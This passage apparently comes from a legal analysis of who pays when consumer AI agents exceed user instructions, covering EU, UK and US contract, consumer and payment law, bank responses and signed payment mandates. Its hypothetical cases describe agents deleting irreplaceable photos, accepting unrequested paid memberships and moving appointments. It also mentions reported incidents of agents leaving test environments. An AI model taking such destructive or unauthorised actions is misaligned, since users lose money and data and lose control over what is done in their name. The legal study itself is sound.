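An agent must match its description in the contract. It must also have the functions and security that are normal for that type of product and that a consumer can reasonably expect, given the company's advertising. An assistant that destroys 140 originals while sorting pictures arguably falls short of this standard. The builder could cite the tests by Zhang and colleagues to argue that overreach is normal for agents. But few consumers know those results, and a promise that users keep the final say gives them reason to expect otherwise.

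A general warning doesn't lower the standard a company must meet. Under Article 8, a company may fall short of what consumers can reasonably expect only if it told the consumer about the particular shortcoming before they made the contract, and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it, for example by ticking a box for that purpose. A sentence in the terms about actions not operating as intended doesn't identify a particular shortcoming, and the consumer doesn't accept it separately from the rest of the terms.

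The rules on proof also favour the user. If a fault appears while the company is supplying a continuous service, the company has to prove that the service met the required standard. The user in the photo case would have to show that the agent removed the pictures and help check whether their own device caused the problem. They would not have to explain what went wrong inside the agent.

The company must first fix the service. If it doesn't, the user can get part of the price back or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. Even a full refund of a €20 monthly fee would cover little of a €380 data recovery bill, so the most important remedy is damages, which the Directive leaves to national law. In Germany, for example, a company that breaches a contract must pay damages unless it shows that it wasn't at fault.

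Contractual damages can include pure economic loss. The users in the subscription and calendar cases could therefore claim their $39.96 and €60 from the builder if the agent's fault caused the loss and national law doesn't treat the loss as too remote. Rida likewise concludes that when an agent exceeds clear instructions, the user's recourse is against the tool's provider, starting with contractual liability.

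The user in the subscription case may also have a claim against the shop. Under Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a shop needs the consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the price of the main purchase. If the shop relied on a pre-ticked box, the consumer is entitled to the money back. The shop could argue that the membership was a separate contract and not an extra payment, but it would then have to show that the consumer agreed to that contract. The shop's position is much better if the box was empty and the agent ticked it.

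Consumers can also cancel most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. That period would have expired long before the user noticed the charge in the fourth month. However, it is a year longer if the shop never told the user about the right to cancel.

### Striking out unfair terms

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 applies to terms that the consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice said that a court applying this test should compare the consumer's position under the term with their position under national law without it. The court should then ask whether a company dealing fairly could have assumed that the consumer would agree to the term in an individual negotiation.

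Without a clause on responsibility, a builder would be liable for a service that performs badly. A clause that shifts this loss to the user clearly creates an imbalance, and hardly anyone would knowingly agree to pay for memberships they hadn't asked for. The builder has a better case for holding users to actions they did request. For example, someone who tells an agent to order ten cartridges shouldn't be able to blame the software for the purchase.

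An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and courts can't rewrite it in a milder form, as the Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012). A court that finds a €100 liability cap unfair must remove it, not raise it to €400. Judges must also consider unfairness on their own initiative once they have the necessary facts, which helps someone claiming €60 without a lawyer.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the six services' terms match several entries on the Directive's list of potentially unfair terms, including limits on consumers' rights after poor performance and the power to change a service without a valid reason. They object most strongly to DeepSeek's terms, which applied only Chinese law even to EU consumers. Their argument about control is also strong, because the company chooses the model and its hidden instructions while the user can only change the request. But a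 term on the list isn't always unfair, and they didn't examine national laws or court decisions on the clauses.

Companies already make different promises in Europe. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care", accepts local law and courts, and applies its $100 cap only to business use. The commitment to care seems to conflict with Pandit and colleagues' finding that all six services disclaimed quality, although a company can promise to take care without promising good results. The European terms still include OpenAI's clause on responsibility for agents.

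Anthropic has taken a similar approach. A version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area makes users responsible for all actions but preserves their statutory rights. An earlier European version (2024) capped Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever was greater, except where the law forbade a limit. The Product Liability Directive bars both companies from using their terms to exclude liability under it.

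The European Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services. It consulted the public between July and October 2025, and Pandit and colleagues submitted their preliminary findings. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so consumers with a dispute today must rely on the existing directives.

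### Damaged files under UK law

The UK has a rule that fits the photo case almost exactly. Section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies when:

- a business supplies digital content to a consumer under a contract
- that content damages a device or other digital content belonging to the consumer
- the damage is of a kind that reasonable care and skill would have prevented.

The business must then repair the damage or pay appropriate compensation. The consumer need not have paid for the content, so an agent offered for free can qualify. In the photo case, the pictures are digital content, they belong to the user, and a builder taking reasonable care would have kept deleted pictures for a while. The user could ask the builder to restore the pictures or pay the €380.

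Unlike the EU's rules on faulty digital services, section 46 makes a builder liable only if it was careless. A builder that tested its agent thoroughly and provided a recovery folder might owe nothing for a loss that no sensible precaution would have prevented. The user also has to show that the agent is digital content, which the Act defines as data produced and supplied in digital form. A phone app qualifies, but a builder whose agent runs on its own servers could argue that it supplies a service instead.

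That argument wouldn't help the builder much. Under section 49, a business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and a consumer can claim damages if it doesn't. A term can't exclude this duty or limit the business's liability to less than the price of the service. Section 46 gives a business more room to limit its liability, as long as the term is fair. A court can strike out an unfair cap under either section.

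Section 46 doesn't cover the membership or the dentist's late fee, because neither involves damage to a device or digital content. The users would have to claim damages for a careless service, and those damages can include lost money if the loss was a foreseeable result of the breach. A shopping agent that may accept paid offers without asking will foreseeably cost its users money.

Users may also benefit from enforcement by the Competition and Markets Authority. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken certain consumer laws, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and require it to compensate customers. Its 2026 guidance on firms' responsibility for the agents they use also fits product builders fairly well, since they too are firms dealing with their own customers.

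### The unfairness test in the US

American contract law gives consumers less protection from these terms. Courts generally enforce "as is" clauses and liability caps unless they are extremely unfair or a statute forbids them. California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's US terms, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. That rule is harder to apply to ordinary carelessness.

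The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act regardless of what users have accepted. An arbitration clause doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
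2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial injury. If an agent signs up 50,000 users for the membership and each loses $39.96, the total loss is about $2 million.

The company would probably argue that users could have avoided the charge by checking their card statements. But checking statements only limits the loss after the first payment, and users can't avoid a charge they haven't been told about. The company's argument would be stronger if the agent had clearly reported the membership and made it easy to cancel.

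To apply the third part, suppose that these 50,000 users were among a million who placed orders. At 7.9 seconds per approval prompt and $15 an hour, asking all of them would take about $33,000 worth of their time. In the consumer experiment on permission policies, 35% of people who decided on every action approved an extra $12 insurance policy. If the same share approved the membership, the prompt would still prevent about $1.3 million in unwanted charges. The benefit of not asking is therefore much smaller than the harm, at least for a recurring payment.

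Individuals can't sue under Section 5, but many states have their own consumer protection statutes, and some make small claims more attractive. A New York consumer who proves that a deceptive practice injured them can recover $50 even if they lost only $39.96, and the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. The user still has to deal with any arbitration clause.

### The in-app purchase cases

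The closest precedent for an agent's unwanted purchases is in-app purchases made by children playing games. Between 2014 and 2017, the FTC brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon for charging account holders for these purchases without their informed consent.

| Company | How charges went through | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | A parent's password opened a 15-minute window for further purchases | Settlement in 2014, at least $32.5 million in refunds |
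| Google | At first no password, later a 30-minute window | Settlement in 2014, at least $19 million in refunds |
| Amazon | At first no password for any in-app charge | Court ruling in 2016, more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds |

Apple's customers often didn't know that the window existed. One told the company that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. The parent had entered a password, so Apple could show that somebody had approved something, but Apple didn't explain in the prompt that the password also allowed later charges. Session-wide permission for an agent works in much the same way.

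Amazon fought its case and lost. The federal judge found that many customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the charges because they didn't know that using a free app could lead to charges. He also counted the time customers spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. That reasoning fits small losses caused by agents, where an hour spent messaging customer service may be worth more to the user than the disputed charge.

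FTC Commissioner Joshua Wright voted against the Apple settlement, arguing that the charges affected a tiny share of Apple's customers and that the FTC hadn't properly weighed them against the convenience of entering a password less often. A product builder could make the same argument about an agent that rarely overreaches. Its success would depend on the share of customers affected and on whether the builder could have added a prompt for paid extras without interrupting the agent's other tasks.

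The analogy has limits. Apple, Google and Amazon ran the stores, processed the payments and kept a share of each payment. A product builder may earn nothing from a membership at an ink shop, in which case its conduct looks less exploitative and it has no charge to refund. Customers' complaints also reached the company running the app store, whereas complaints about an agent may be spread over hundreds of shops that don't know software placed the order. Only the Amazon case ended in a judgment, and it came from a trial court, whose rulings don't bind other courts.

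Since then, the FTC has also lost one way to get refunds for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had used to seek refunds directly in court doesn't allow them. The FTC can still negotiate refunds in a settlement, or pursue them by a slower route that requires proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a subscription and obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The Act would apply to the ink shop in the subscription case, but courts have not yet decided whether an AI agent's click can count as its user's informed consent.

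### Ferguson's statement and the FTC inquiry

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said that companies describe agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability for outcomes they caused. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, people don't ask what to do about the tool. He also said that existing product liability and consumer protection law should have a chance to work before Congress writes new laws.

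Ferguson's comparison is easiest to apply when a company instructs its own agent. In the photo case, the user gave the instruction and the tool did something else. A company could even use the comparison against the user, who told the tool to act. Ferguson's broader point still rules out the excuse that the agent decided for itself, but it doesn't determine whether the user, the builder or the model developer should pay.

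Ferguson had earlier been wary of using Section 5 against AI companies. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected that the FTC was punishing a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool, without proof of substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in late 2025, under his leadership.

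The two positions are compatible. The concern in *Rytr* was that customers might use the tool to deceive other people. An agent that overreaches instead harms its own customer, and the charge on the card statement is evidence of the injury. Under Ferguson's reasoning, the FTC would still have a difficult case if it had only laboratory tests showing that an agent might overreach. Complaints and refund records would be much more useful.

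By early October, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. CBS News later reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Break-ins to other companies' systems prompted the investigation, so it may reveal little about deleted photographs or unwanted memberships.

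Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need permanent logs of who authorised a task and which limits applied. This is a sensible prediction of what investigators will request, but a remark at a conference doesn't create a duty to keep logs.

Product builders should also be careful with their advertising, because Section 5 covers deception as well as unfairness. A company risks a deception case if it promises users control over every important action while knowing that its agent often acts without asking. A warning in the terms of service doesn't remove that risk, because the FTC doesn't generally let small print correct a misleading headline.

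### When a company's own agent misleads a customer

People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as proof that companies are liable for their AI. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

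Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal for small disputes in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

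The decision is not binding elsewhere, and its facts differ from the three invented cases. Air Canada's chatbot gave information on the airline's behalf, and the harm came from Moffatt's reliance on false information. A personal agent acts for the user, who may not learn of the change until later. *Moffatt* would be closer to the photo case if the user had asked the assistant whether deleted pictures were recoverable, been wrongly told that they were, and then approved the deletion. It would also be closer if the ink shop's own chatbot had told the user's agent that the membership was free.

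### Comparing the three cases

| Case | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo case | Good contract claim against the builder for €380 | Good claim under section 46 if the builder was careless | The terms exclude or cap most of the loss |
| Subscription case | Refund from the shop if it ticked the box, otherwise damages from the builder | As in the EU, but a claim against the builder may require carelessness | Best suited to the FTC or a state consumer claim |
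| Calendar case | Reasonable contract claim against the builder for €60 | Reasonable claim for a careless service | Weak unless many users have the same problem |

The EU results assume that the user has a contract with the builder and that national law allows damages for the loss. The UK's rules on extra payments and pre-ticked boxes are much like the EU's. In either place, the subscription user can't collect the same $39.96 from both the shop and the builder. If the shop ticked the box, claiming from the shop is simpler because the user doesn't have to prove anything about the agent.

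The four-month delay could reduce a claim against the builder, because courts usually expect claimants to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. If a judge decided that the user should have noticed the charge on the second card statement and cancelled, the damages would fall to $19.98. A builder whose agent reported only "ink ordered" would have trouble arguing this, since the report gave the user no reason to look.

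In the calendar case, the builder might say that the user could have asked the dental practice to restore the original appointment. Whether that was possible depends on when the user found out. A user who was promptly told about the move and ignored it will have trouble claiming the €60. In the US, the user would also have to persuade a court that the agent's terms don't make them responsible for the message to the dentist. The FTC is unlikely to take up the problem until many other patients have complained.

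## Recovering money the agent spent

A user whose agent spends money without permission may be able to get it back from their bank or card issuer without suing anyone. These must usually refund an *unauthorised transaction*, a payment that the law treats as made without the account holder's consent. It is disputed whether that includes a payment by an agent that the user set up and gave the means to pay. Of the three invented cases, this matters only in the subscription case. In the other two, one user pays a recovery firm and the other a dental practice, and banks don't refund payments that their customers chose to make themselves.

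### Where to ask first

A user who spots the membership should remove the agent's access to the shop and cancel the membership, because each month costs another $9.99. The user can return unwanted goods under the shop's returns policy. EU consumers also have a 14-day right to cancel, but US law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

The user should then ask the shop for a refund. This takes one message, and the user doesn't have to work out whether the model, the framework or the checkout page was at fault. The shop has a reason to agree, because a bank can reverse the payment through the card network (a *chargeback*), and the shop usually pays a fee when that happens.

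If the shop refuses or stalls, the user can dispute the payment with the bank or card issuer. The time limits keep running while the shop decides, so disputing early and withdrawing the dispute if the shop pays is safer. Kiplinger recommends disputing in writing and taking screenshots of all transactions. The user should keep the original request and the agent's log with these records. The user can seek any money still missing through a contract or consumer law claim against the agent's provider.

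| Type of dispute | Time limit | What the user may have to bear |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card, unauthorised transfer | 60 days from the first statement showing it | Up to $50, or $500 after slow reporting of a lost or stolen card, plus any further transfers after the 60 days |
| US credit card, unauthorised use | No fixed limit | Up to $50 |
| US credit card, billing error | Written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge | Nothing, if the issuer accepts the error |
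| EU account, unauthorised payment | Without undue delay, and within 13 months of the payment | Up to €50 if someone misused the card, or everything after gross negligence |

### Debit cards and Regulation E

In the US, *Regulation E* implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The last condition can defeat a small claim, because the bank can argue that the user benefited if the membership saved them $6 on delivery.

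The definition also excludes transfers started by someone to whom the consumer gave the *access device* (a card, code or other means of access to the account), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker use the card is fully liable for transfers that go beyond that permission, until the consumer notifies the bank.

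Banks can argue that an agent is in the same position as the co-worker. On this view, someone who gives an agent a debit card number and tells it to spend no more than $38 has lent out the card. The bank never saw that instruction and didn't choose the agent, while the customer could have ended the risk with a phone call.

The customer could reply that the exclusion applies only to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. This argument doesn't help the customer much. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can say that the customer started the transfer. If the company running the agent started it, the exclusion can apply because the company is an organisation and the customer gave it the card number.

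The user has a better reply in the subscription case, where the agent signed in to the ink shop with a stored password and the shop already held the card. The user can say they gave the agent a means of access to a shop account, not to a bank account. The bank could answer that the user gave the card to the shop, and that the shop started the monthly charges. The user's argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed. It is much weaker if the user gave the agent a card number or a banking password, even if the agent broke a clear instruction.

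Other parts of the law help customers more. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, and no contract can waive the customer's rights under the Act. Carelessness doesn't increase the customer's liability, even if, in the commentary's example, the customer writes the PIN on the card. A bank therefore can't refuse a refund just because using an agent was unwise.

A company that takes regular payments from a consumer's bank account must also have an authorisation that the consumer has signed or "similarly authenticated", and must give the consumer a copy. The user could argue that an agent's click doesn't authenticate the user. If a court agreed, the shop would be in breach, and an individual can claim between $100 and $1,000 on top of the actual loss, plus legal fees. The user has one year to sue. This makes a $39.96 dispute more worthwhile, though the user would have to take the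 shop to court or arbitration rather than just ask a bank.

To prevent further charges, the user can tell the bank that the agent's payments are no longer authorised, which ends the exclusion for later transfers. The user can also stop a recurring payment by notifying the bank at least three business days before it is due.

### Credit cards

Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act, which defines unauthorised use differently. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The inclusion of apparent authority helps the card issuer, because it depends partly on how the transaction looked to the shop.

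In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company gave a pilot a fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court held that the charges weren't unauthorised, because the company, by giving him the card, had made him appear entitled to use it. A card issuer could make the same argument about an agent that buys a membership with a card it was supposed to use only for ink.

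The cardholder's best answer is that an agent can look different from a pilot. If the ink shop had known it was dealing with software that had a $38 limit, it would have had no good reason to think the software could accept a subscription, but it saw only a signed-in customer.

Even a cardholder who wins this argument may gain nothing from the Act's $50 limit on liability, because the issuer can hold the customer liable for the first $50 and the whole loss here is $39.96. Many banks waive this liability. Wells Fargo, for example, promises that customers won't be responsible for "promptly reported unauthorized card transactions", but it might dispute that a report made after four months was prompt.

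The credit card user can instead report a *billing error*, which includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer "or the consumer's designee" didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days, and the user can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The issuer might argue that the agent was a designee and accepted the membership, but the user would reply that they had designated it only to accept ink.

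A cardholder can also bring a complaint about a purchase against the card issuer instead of the seller, but normally only if the purchase cost more than $50 and was made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. The cardholder must first have tried to settle with the seller, and can claim no more than the unpaid part of the charge. A $9.99 membership is too cheap to qualify. The investor Jason Yeh's $200 restaurant cancellation fee would be large enough, but he would still need a good reason for not owing it.

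### Consent under EU payment law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. This might be a PIN, a fingerprint in the banking app or, for some payments, an instruction through the shop. If the payer didn't consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment.

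When a customer denies consenting to a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment properly. A record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The Directive also has no equivalent of Regulation E's exclusion for people to whom the consumer gave the card.

The form of consent matters a great deal when an agent spends money. For many online payments, an EU bank must check two independent things, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. Suppose the user's banking app displayed "$38 to the ink shop" and the user approved it with a fingerprint. The bank's own record of what the user agreed to doesn't include the membership, so the user has a good claim to all four monthly payments. If the app displayed $47.99, the price of the ink plus the first month, the user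 would have more trouble disputing that month, though that single approval doesn't show consent to the later payments.

A bank's best argument is that the user agreed to let the shop pass on instructions for a stored card, chose the agent, and gave it the shop password. The agent then accepted the membership through the channel the user had set up. On this view, the bank received consent in the agreed form, and the private instruction to buy only ink is a matter between the user and the product builder. This argument is more persuasive if the user had earlier approved a general arrangement for future payments to the shop. Without that approval, the user has the better case, because agreeing to a way of giving consent doesn't mean consenting to every payment made that way.

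Users who give an agent their banking password take a bigger risk. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and those who fail to through gross negligence bear the full loss from unauthorised payments. Banks will probably argue that sharing a password with an unvetted agent counts as gross negligence.

The law does provide a safer route. Licensed companies called payment initiation services can start payments from a customer's account, and banks must generally give them access when the customer consents. If such a service starts an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. An agent company could obtain a licence or work through a licensed partner. The customer wouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake before getting the money back.

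If the shop had collected the membership by euro direct debit, the user could reclaim each payment within eight weeks without giving a reason. Whether the user had consented would matter only for older payments.

The EU is replacing the Directive with a Payment Services Regulation that will apply without separate national laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The new rules apply only after a transition period of more than a year, so the 2015 Directive still governs payments made in December 2026. The agreement also requires banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank, but this won't help with overreach, which involves no fraudster.

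### How US banks responded in late 2026

JPMorgan's executives have said that customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials does something unwanted (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). On 13 October 2026, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that it wouldn't let just any outside agent in because doing so was too risky for clients and the bank. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). A spokesperson added that the bank turns away agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing through approved providers.

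Other banks soon followed. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions. Bank of America limited their access until it could establish who is liable for payments they authorise, and said a person should approve money leaving an account.

Besides security, banks have a financial concern. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would be good for customers and expensive for banks. The security risk is real, but a bank that cared only about security could let agents prepare a transfer and ask the customer to approve it. Hong describes a similar arrangement at the German firm Scalable Capital, whose customers can use ChatGPT or Claude to set up trades but must approve each one.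 The assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

In November, several banks stated the risk to customers in writing. Citi (2026) cautions customers in its online user agreement against using outside agents at all. If they use one anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". Customers are responsible even for actions that "exceed the authority granted by you except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi's own AI tools are exempt from these terms, so the customer's risk from the same mistake could depend on whose software made it.

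Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes similar terms, in force since 24 November, under which requests through an outside agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), relaying a *Wired* report, the customer is liable even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a statutory protection applies. The idea predates AI agents. In May, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated as authorised the transactions made by people the customer had appointed, "including those you did not want or intend".

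PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a consultancy blog post that relays reporting by TechCrunch. The post adds that the banks said they wouldn't reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones.

A bank can't use its terms to remove rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Citi's terms change little for a customer who gave an agent a banking password, because Regulation E's exclusion already puts most of the loss on the customer. The terms are weaker when a hacker steals the password from the agent's provider. Citi would treat the hacker's payments as authorised too, but the Act should still protect the customer, who never gave the hacker anything.

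Citi's new section applies only when an agent uses Citi's website or app. The agent in the subscription case used neither. It signed in to the ink shop, and the shop charged the card. A bank that rejects the user's dispute therefore has to rely on the payment rules and the card agreement rather than its new terms on agents.

The banks' approach has drawn criticism and a few alternatives:

- In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.
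- PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, said that AI developers must also take responsibility for accidents with payments, according to The Korea Daily.
- Meta, whose agent Muse can connect to financial accounts, wouldn't tell *Fortune* whether the feature could survive further blocks. It said it was developing a standard called Poppy with the customer service company Sierra, so that a personal agent can identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission.

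Demchak's position is reasonable about the cause of the loss, since a bank doesn't train the model or choose the agent's tools. But that doesn't mean the customer should have to seek the money from the developer. A bank could refund a small loss and then recover it from the agent company, as EU banks do with licensed payment services. US banks have no comparable statutory right against agent companies, so they would need contracts with them.

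The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, has long campaigned to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that fraudsters trick people into making. A different amendment would be needed to cover payments made when a customer's own software does more than the customer asked. Until Congress passes one, courts will probably have to decide these cases. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers likewise expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection law.

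### When a website refuses the agent

Shops can also turn agents away. In March 2026, Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent Comet (*Amazon v. Perplexity*), even though customers had given Comet permission to use their accounts. Perplexity appealed, and in June the case was before the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to PYMNTS.

A user's permission alone therefore doesn't oblige a website to admit the agent. If the ruling stands, large shops could favour their own agents over rivals. The Korea Daily reports that Amazon has also blocked purchases through Muse.

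The case is about access and doesn't determine who pays for an unwanted purchase, but it could affect disputes indirectly. A shop that admits agents and can recognise them will find it harder to claim that it thought a human customer had read the membership offer. If a shop bans agents, it can argue that the user broke its rules, but it would have trouble explaining why that entitles it to keep $39.96 for a membership the user didn't want.

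### Signed mandates and agent payment schemes

Banks and shops usually can't see what the user told the agent, so several payment schemes try to record the user's instruction in a form that others can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses *mandates*, digital documents signed with a cryptographic key. If anyone alters a signed mandate, even by changing $38 to $48, the signature no longer matches.

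In its original version, the protocol has three kinds of mandate:

| Mandate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent mandate | What the agent may buy while the user is away, with limits such as price and time |
| Cart mandate | The exact items, price and shop for one purchase |
| Payment mandate | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present, for the bank and card network |

If the user is present, they sign the cart mandate after seeing the basket. If they will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, and the agent has to stay within it.

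The card networks have built related schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them *tokens*, stand-in card numbers that the network can restrict to a particular agent and purpose. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its messages to a shop, so the shop can tell it from an unknown program. But identifying an agent doesn't prove that it is doing what the user wants, and an approved agent can still accept a membership the user didn't request.

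A limit prevents a loss only if it is narrow enough and someone enforces it. Suppose the user signs an intent mandate for one order of ink at up to $50, to leave room for postage. If the shop adds the first month's membership, the total is $47.99, and a check on the amount alone would approve it. A token that works only once would block the other three membership payments and cut the loss from $39.96 to $9.99. A check on the items as well as the amount would block the membership altogether.

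None of these schemes changes the statutes on unauthorised payments, but the evidence they supply could change the outcome of a dispute. A user with a signed mandate for one ink cartridge can prove that the membership was outside the agent's actual authority. If the shop and bank received the mandate before the payment, the user can also argue that both knew the limit, which would weaken an argument from apparent authority. The mandate might also count as telling the bank in advance which of the agent's transfers were not authorised. However, Regulation E's exclusion was written for a customer who withdraws permission, and a bank could object that setting a spending limit isn't the same as withdrawing permission.

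Mandates can also hurt the user. If someone signs a mandate for "household supplies, up to $100 a month", the shop has good evidence that they authorized ink or a delivery membership, since both might fit that description. People who write short, vague requests will probably sign broad mandates too, particularly if the agent drafts the text. A signature on such a mandate should count for no more than any other approval of a vague prompt.

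For now, a company's promise to pay may help a consumer more than a signed record would. American Express's protection against mistaken purchases by agents doesn't depend on whether the purchase was legally unauthorised. Customers of other issuers can limit their losses by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger advises.

### The subscription case in figures

Suppose the shop charges $9.99 on the 5th of each month from January to April 2027, and the bank sends a statement on the last day of each month. The user notices the membership on 1 May. The shop refuses a refund, and the user writes to the bank the same day. The user hasn't benefited from the membership, and any US bank involved waives the first $50.

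| Payment method | Refund if the bank treats the charges as authorised | Refund if the user's argument succeeds | Left with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | $0 | $29.97 | $9.99 |
| US credit card, billing error | $0 | $19.98 | $19.98 |
| EU account | $0 | $39.96 | $0 |

For the debit card, the 60 days run from the January statement and end on 1 April. The user is still protected for the three charges before that date but is liable for the April charge if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

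For credit cards, by contrast, each charge has its own 60-day deadline, counted from the statement on which it first appeared. The deadlines for the January and February charges passed on 1 April and 29 April, so only the March and April charges are in time. The issuer can still attempt a chargeback for the older ones, because card network rules commonly allow 120 days and the January charge was 116 days old on 1 May.

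All four payments fall within the EU's 13-month reporting limit. The user must still report them promptly after noticing them, and a user who noticed the first charge in January but didn't report it until May could lose some or all of the refund.

The chances of success differ, as do the amounts. The EU user has the best chance, especially if the banking app showed only the price of the ink. The US credit card user has a fair chance, because they can dispute the charge as one for a service they never accepted. The US debit card user is the most likely to get nothing from the bank, and would do better to press the shop for proof that the user, not just the agent, authorised a monthly payment.

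## Dividing the duty to prevent overreach by design

Liability and refund rules decide who pays after an agent has overreached. They can also help prevent future cases, because a company that must pay for lost pictures has a reason to add a recovery folder. This incentive is weak when losses are small, since few users make claims and those claims often fail under the law. An assessor should therefore also ask who should have prevented the change, and how.

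### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should be just and should also reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, a loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

Under the Hand formula, a party should take a precaution if the burden of doing so is less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. The formula tests one party's conduct at a time. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a tug's crew retied a barge badly in New York harbour, and the barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before. Judge Hand decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of its own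 loss. The formula can therefore count against a victim, such as a user who kept no backup, as well as a company.

A court applying the formula has to estimate what a precaution would have cost and achieved, which is a lot of work for a €60 claim. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a simpler test, in which the court decides only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the answer. That party bears the loss. For a consumer agent, it is usually the product builder, which can study complaints and logs from millions of tasks and change the product. The user sees one task and can't change the delete tool, but knows which files have no other copy.

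### What a prompt costs and what it saves

Suppose that an agent overreaches in 2 tasks out of every 1,000 and that each overreach costs the user €30. The expected loss is

0.002 × €30 = €0.06 per task.

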